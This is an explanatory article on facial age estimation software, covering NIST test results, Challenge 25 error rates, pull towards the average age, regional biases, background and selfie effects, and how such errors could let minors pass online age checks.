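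*Uncertainty-Aware Remaining Lifespan Prediction from Images* (2025) points out that FaceAge does not give calibrated estimates of remaining lifespan. *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy*, which applied a face-age model to patients with early lung cancer, lists cosmetic procedures and sun exposure among the factors it did not account for.

IBTimes Australia's *AI Model Trained on 40 Million Faces Predicts Cancer Mortality Risk* reports that independent experts want the newer networks validated prospectively, meaning that researchers make the predictions first and then follow the patients. IBTimes UK's *Could Your Face Reveal Your Cancer Survival Odds?* reports that nobody knows whether using the predictions to choose treatments would help patients live longer, and warns that people who look older could receive too little treatment. A clinic whose lighting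 makes every face look older would put more of its patients at that risk.

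## Government tests and online age checks

Age checks at shop tills and on websites often rely on the face alone and must take only seconds, whereas a doctor can check a face-age estimate against the patient's chart. Laws have made such checks common. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) lists seven US states with age-check laws for social media or adult material. It is a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests the software that companies hope to sell for these checks.

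NIST accepts entries to its age estimation test from developers worldwide, free of charge, as often as every four months. Developers submit a finished program, and NIST runs it without asking how it works or what photographs it was trained on. This lets competitors keep their methods secret, but it makes errors hard to trace to the training data. The test uses about 11 million photographs from four government collections.

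| Collection | Photographs | Ages | How staff took the photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visas | 6.2 million | 0–99 | At US consulates in Mexico; a minority are photographs of paper prints |
| Arrests | 1.5 million | 18–99 | With standard police equipment; mostly sharp and well exposed, head close to frontal |
| Immigration offices | 1.1 million | 14–98 | With a dedicated camera and lighting; frontal pose, no glasses, plain and usually white background |
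| Border crossings | 2.7 million | 14–91 | With a webcam, in a hurry; heads turned or tilted by up to 45 degrees, some faces dark against a bright background |

On the visa photographs, the best program's mean absolute error (MAE) fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024 and 2.3 by November 2026. The gains were more uneven than these averages suggest, because no 2024 program beat the 2014 winner on more than 61% of the photographs. Programs are most accurate on small children. In 2024 the most accurate program, from Incode, missed by about four months on average for babies under one and by 3.5 years for 30-year-olds.

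### Challenge 25

British shops commonly ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification, although the legal age for buying alcohol is 18. The seven-year buffer allows for mistakes. NIST tests software in the same way, with a legal age L and a higher challenge age T. Anyone whose estimate is T or more goes through, and everyone else needs another proof of age. Two error rates follow:

false positive rate = (people under L with an estimate of T or more) / (all people under L),

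false negative rate = (people of L or over with an estimate below T) / (all people of L or over).

Hanaoka and colleagues updated their report in August 2025 with results for 33 programs. On the immigration office portraits, with T = 25, the false positive rate for 17-year-olds ranged from 1.9% for the best program to 52.2% for the worst. The rate rises steeply with age. The best program, from Idemia, let through 0.1% of 14-year-olds and 1.9% of 17-year-olds, and would have let through 10.2% of 20-year-olds where the legal age is 21. A program therefore looks safer in a test with many 14-year-olds than in one with many 17-year-olds.

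The false negative rate should be compared with that of a perfect estimator, because the rule sends young adults to a further check even when the software makes no mistakes. Hanaoka and colleagues count every age from 18 to 71 equally, so a perfect estimator would send 13.0% of adults to a further check (those aged 18 to 24, or 7 of the 54 ages). Regula's program sent slightly fewer, 12.6%, because it put some people in their early twenties at 25 or over. With T = 28, a perfect estimator would send 18.5%, and Regula's program sent 19.0%. For the better programs, nearly all false negatives come from the buffer between 18 and T.

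### Who leads depends on the test

The latest results date from 6 November 2026. *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case*, an analysis by the trade news site Biometric Update, covers up to 61 programs and finds a different leader in almost every test.

| What NIST measured | Photographs | Leading developer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, all ages | Visas | ROC | 2.3 years |
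| Error, ages 0–12 | Visas | Rigrai | 0.91 years |
| Error, ages 13–17 | Visas | Innovatrics | 1.45 years |
| Error, ages 18–64 | Visas | ROC | 2.6 years |
| Error, ages 65 and over | Visas | Onfido | 3.0 years |
| Average bias over 12 groups by sex and region of birth | Immigration offices | Idemia | 0.5 years |
| Error at different image resolutions | Arrests | Yoti | 1.7 years |
| False positive rate, L = 18 and T = 25 | Border crossings | Intellicheck | 0.2% for men, 0.3% for women |

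Some of these leads are tiny. Among teenagers, the runner-up was 0.02 years behind, or about a week. Rankings can also change quickly. Innovatrics rose from 24th to first among teenagers from one version to the next, while its results for adults hardly changed. Shufti's new version cut its error for people aged 65 and over from 10.3 years to 5.9, but its error for children rose from 2.9 years to 11.9.

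The resolution test measures resolution by the number of pixels between a person's eyes, which falls as the person moves away from the camera. It uses only mugshots of white men aged 18 to 30, so it is a poor guide to how resolution affects estimates for women or children. The border results are more useful to a shop with a cheap camera, and they have improved considerably. In 2024 the lowest false positive rate for girls aged 14 to 17 on border photographs was 10.6%. However, this rate doesn't show how many adults the same program turns away, and a program can lower it by guessing younger ages for everyone.

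By Biometric Update's count, only one of the 61 programs, Idemia's, has a false positive rate under 1% for both sexes, at both the British and American thresholds, on every type of photograph NIST used for this test.

### Why the young look older and the old look younger

Most programs, whatever their rank, overestimate the ages of younger people and underestimate those of older people. Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy*, an analysis of NIST's results from August 2026, describes this as a broad tendency. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, a study of India's Aadhaar system, found the same pattern on all seven datasets for which it reports errors by age. SwinAge, the estimator in that study, overestimated the ages of people under 20 by 0.3 years on the ID photographs and by 5.8 years on the celebrity photographs in CACD2000. It underestimated the ages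 of people 60 or over by 2.2 and 8.8 years, respectively.

An estimator that uses only the face will overestimate teenagers' ages, because the face is an imprecise guide to age and the safest guess is somewhat closer to the average age. A program that overestimates every teenager's age by four years therefore may not be using a shortcut such as makeup or the background.

Suppose the people in the training photographs have an average age of 35, with a standard deviation of 10 years. Suppose also that reading the face gives the right age on average, with an error whose standard deviation is 5 years. The estimate with the smallest squared error is then

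estimate = 35 + w · (reading − 35), with w = 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8.

A 17-year-old who looks exactly 17 gets an estimate of 35 + 0.8 · (−18) = 20.6, which is 3.6 years too high. A 65-year-old who looks 65 gets 59, which is six years too low, and a 35-year-old who looks 35 gets 35. This pull toward 35 lowers the standard deviation of the error from 5 years to 4.5 overall, but it makes the estimates less accurate for people far from that age. It also reduces the variance of the estimates to 80% of the variance of the real ages in this example. The national ID study found 82% on AgeDB and 97% on the ID photographs.

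Poor photographs strengthen the pull. If a dark or blurred picture gives the reading an error of 10 years, w falls to 0.5 and the 17-year-old is estimated to be 26. They would then pass Challenge 25 even without a beard, makeup or any other misleading cue.

When a model pulls its estimates towards the average age, it affects people of the same age alike, as long as their pictures are equally good. It overestimates the ages of people younger than about the average and underestimates the ages of older people. A shortcut makes estimates differ between people of the same age depending on whether the cue is present. The useful comparison is therefore between 17-year-olds with and without glasses, or in front of different backgrounds. Editing a photo to change only the glasses or the background, then comparing the two versions, isolates the effect of that cue.

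The pull matters even where it is not a shortcut. In the national ID study, SwinAge was off by only about three years on average, yet it classed 21.4% of the people recorded as 60 or over as under 60, and only 2.6% of the younger people as 60 or over. Part of this imbalance arises because the records stop at age 75, so a larger share of the older group is close to the threshold. If the test had equal numbers of people at every age and the errors were symmetrical, this would make the older group's error rate about four times the younger group's. The actual ratio is about eight, and the pull is a likely reason for the rest.

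The recorded ages may also be wrong, because people declared their own. A government audit in India found more than 57,000 people under 60 receiving old-age pensions. If a 56-year-old claims to be 60 and the software correctly estimates that they are under 60, these figures count the estimate as an error. The study acknowledges that it measures agreement with the recorded age, which is what the software is supposed to check.

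### Regional differences in the direction of error

NIST compares regions by country of birth, leaving out countries such as the United States and France, where birthplace is a poor guide to ancestry. In August 2026 the leading programs tended to overestimate the ages of people born in East Africa, while their estimates for East Europeans were slightly low or about right. Such errors matter most near an age threshold. On the office portraits, an average of 70% of 24-year-old East African men were estimated to be 25 or over across all the programs, compared with 51% of East European women of the same age. On the border photographs, group averages ranged from 47% to 80%.

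The direction of this difference can vary, though. In the 2024 test, Dermalog's program estimated higher ages, relative to true age, for East European women than for West African women. The table gives its average error in years, where a plus sign means the estimates were too high.

| Real age | East European women | West African women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | +5.4 | +2.2 | 3.2 |
| 25 | +1.9 | −1.4 | 3.3 |
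| 35 | −0.7 | −4.3 | 3.6 |
| 40 | −1.2 | −5.0 | 3.8 |

The errors go from positive to negative down each column, which shows the pull towards the average. The regional difference stays between three and four years throughout, so this pull, which affects both groups, cannot explain it.

A steady gap could arise if the network pulled the two groups' estimates towards different averages. If the East European women in the training photographs had been 15 years older on average than the West African women, and the network could tell the groups apart, it would pull each group's estimates towards that group's average. With w = 0.8, the estimates would differ by 0.2 · 15 = 3 years at every age. The network would be treating ancestry as evidence of age, a shortcut like the use of gender in the IMDb photographs. Differences in makeup, sun exposure or the way skin ages could also produce a steady gap.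 NIST cannot decide between these explanations without knowing the training data.

For 17-year-old men in the office portraits, with T = 25, Neurotechnology's first program had false positive rates of 84% for West Africans, 76% for East Africans, 36% for East Asians and 6% for East Europeans. In the next version, the rates fell to 10% for West Africans and 12% for East Africans, while the East Asian rate was 37% and the East European rate was still 6%. Both versions were tested on the same photographs, so most of the gap for African men came from the program, not their faces. Hanaoka and colleagues expect such gaps where developers train on too few people from a group. The newest programs have smaller gaps, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, from May 2026.

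### What a cue that fails on one group does at the threshold

Suppose a website uses Challenge 25 with a program whose errors follow a bell curve around the real age, with a standard deviation of 4 years. The program has learned that makeup suggests an adult, which shifts its estimates three years too high for the whole of a group where girls start wearing makeup at 14. It has also learned that a smooth chin suggests a boy, which shifts its estimates three years too low for another group, where few grown men have beards. A three-year shift is realistic, since drawn stubble alone raised children's estimates by 2.9 years on average in the tests by Sarridis and colleagues.

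| Effect of the cue on the group | 17-year-olds who get through | 27-year-olds who need another proof of age |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 31% |
| Estimates three years too high | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Estimates three years too low | 0.3% | 60% |

In the first group, more than four times as many 17-year-olds get through as in a group the cue does not affect, and adults also pass more easily than adults in the other groups. In the other group, children are well protected, but most 27-year-olds have to show a document, and those without one lose access. These effects hardly show in the MAE, which is 3.2 years without the cue and 4.0 years with it, whether the cue raises or lowers the estimates. If the two groups are the same size, the average signed error across both is zero.

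Raising the challenge age to 28 brings the share of 17-year-olds in the first group who pass back to 2.3%. It also sends 60% of 27-year-olds in the unaffected groups to a further check, up from 31%. Removing the software's reliance on the cue would avoid these extra checks, but the company running the website usually can't retrain the software it buys.

### What plain backgrounds can hide

NIST's office portraits are good for measuring regional differences because the camera, lighting and background are nearly the same for everyone. The same uniformity makes them a poor test for shortcuts. A program that added five years when it detected bookshelves and subtracted five when it detected bedroom posters would make neither adjustment to a portrait taken against a white wall, so it would score as well as an otherwise identical program that ignored backgrounds. Their scores would differ only on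 photographs taken at home.

NIST also tells each program whether a photograph is an official portrait, a mugshot or a "wild" picture from the border. Everyone in the mugshot collection is an adult, so a program that never answered below 18 for a mugshot would gain some accuracy without getting better at estimating age from faces. Nothing in NIST's report suggests that a developer did this, but a developer could reasonably tune a program separately for each type of photograph, and the types don't include selfies.

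The border photographs vary more, and NIST has both a border and an office photograph of many people. Hanaoka and colleagues compared the signed errors on pairs taken within two years of each other, of people aged 14 to 36. This comes close to a paired edit that changes the camera. They split the people into 12 groups by sex and region. Dermalog's program gave higher estimates on the border photographs in every group, with median shifts from 0.7 to 4.6 years, while Unissey's gave lower estimates in every group, by 1.3 to 2.8 years.

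A change of camera, pose and lighting can shift the estimate of a person's age by several years, and in opposite directions for different programs. A stronger pull towards the average age might explain why Dermalog's estimates rose for these young people, but not why Unissey's fell for the teenagers among them. Hanaoka and colleagues did not separate the effects of sharpness, exposure and head position, so the cause is unknown.

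The test of glasses used 16,677 pairs of photographs from the border collection, covering 9,181 people, with each pair showing the same person with and without glasses. Dermalog's and Incode's programs estimated higher ages with glasses for both men and women. Yoti's did so only for women, and ROC's estimated higher ages without glasses for both sexes. Because these are real photographs, they are firmer evidence than generated edits that sensitivity to glasses differs between programs. The photographs in a pair can still differ in other ways, such as lighting or how tired the person looks.

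NIST excludes disguises, cosmetics and other attempts to fool the camera, so its rankings do not show which programs would withstand a drawn-on beard.

### Selfies

The pictures in NIST's report that most resemble home selfies are by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000. NIST bought 1,991 of his pictures. From 2009 to 2015 he used one model of camera and held it in the same way, but his hair, clothes, rooms and lighting changed. His real age rises by 1/365 of a year from one picture to the next, but the estimates jumped by 1 to 3 years on average, depending on which of the 33 programs made them.

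The six programs in the 2024 report also overestimated Kalina's age in nearly every picture, often by about five years. Hanaoka and colleagues suggest that something about his looks may make him seem older, or that the programs may be "sensitive to information beyond the facial region". The second would be a shortcut. Pasting his face onto the same plain background in all 1,991 pictures would help to decide between them, because any jump in the estimates caused by the room would disappear, though the original lighting on his skin would remain.

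He is one person, and an adult for the whole series, so the pictures give no direct evidence about teenagers. But the daily jumps matter for any service that lets people try again. If the errors differ from one selfie to the next, a 17-year-old who fails the check may pass with a new picture taken in another room. If each attempt had an independent 2.3% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 21% chance of passing at least once. Attempts by the same person are not independent, since a young-looking face stays young-looking, so the true figure is lower for most people and higher for the few who look old for their age. A service can reduce the risk by averaging several pictures or limiting attempts.

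Companies have far more selfies than NIST does. In Yoti's own selfie test, described in a white paper quoted by Biometric Update, raising the challenge age from 21 to 25 for a service with a legal age of 18 cut the share of 14- to 17-year-olds who got through from 1.10% to 0.04%. In NIST's August 2025 tables, an earlier Yoti program with a challenge age of 25 let through 0.8% of boys and 5.6% of girls in that age range on the office portraits.

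Those two results come from different software, different people and different types of photograph, so they don't show how much of the gap is due to selfies being easier. Yoti trains its models mainly on close-cropped selfies, so its own test is closer to one that uses photographs from the same source as the training data, and networks generally do much worse on photographs from a new collection. The close crop should at least remove most of the background.

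An independent selfie test would need photographs of children with verified ages, which are scarce. Biometric Update's *New facial age estimation training datasets from Unidata capture kids, teens aging* cites UK research that found too few good, representative photographs of children for training and testing. The article is about Unidata, which sells such photographs and has a collection covering about 2,500 people aged 7 to 21.

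A few hundred volunteers could be enough to look for shortcuts if each took many pictures. Researchers could ask every volunteer for selfies in a bedroom, a kitchen and outdoors, with and without glasses, in daylight and lamplight, and on an old phone and a new one. The spread of each person's estimates would show how much these conditions matter, even if the person's exact age were unknown. With verified ages, researchers could also count how often a change of room moves someone under 18 past the challenge age. The volunteers would have to include enough 16- and 17-year-olds from each region, since a shift of three years is most likely to let them through.
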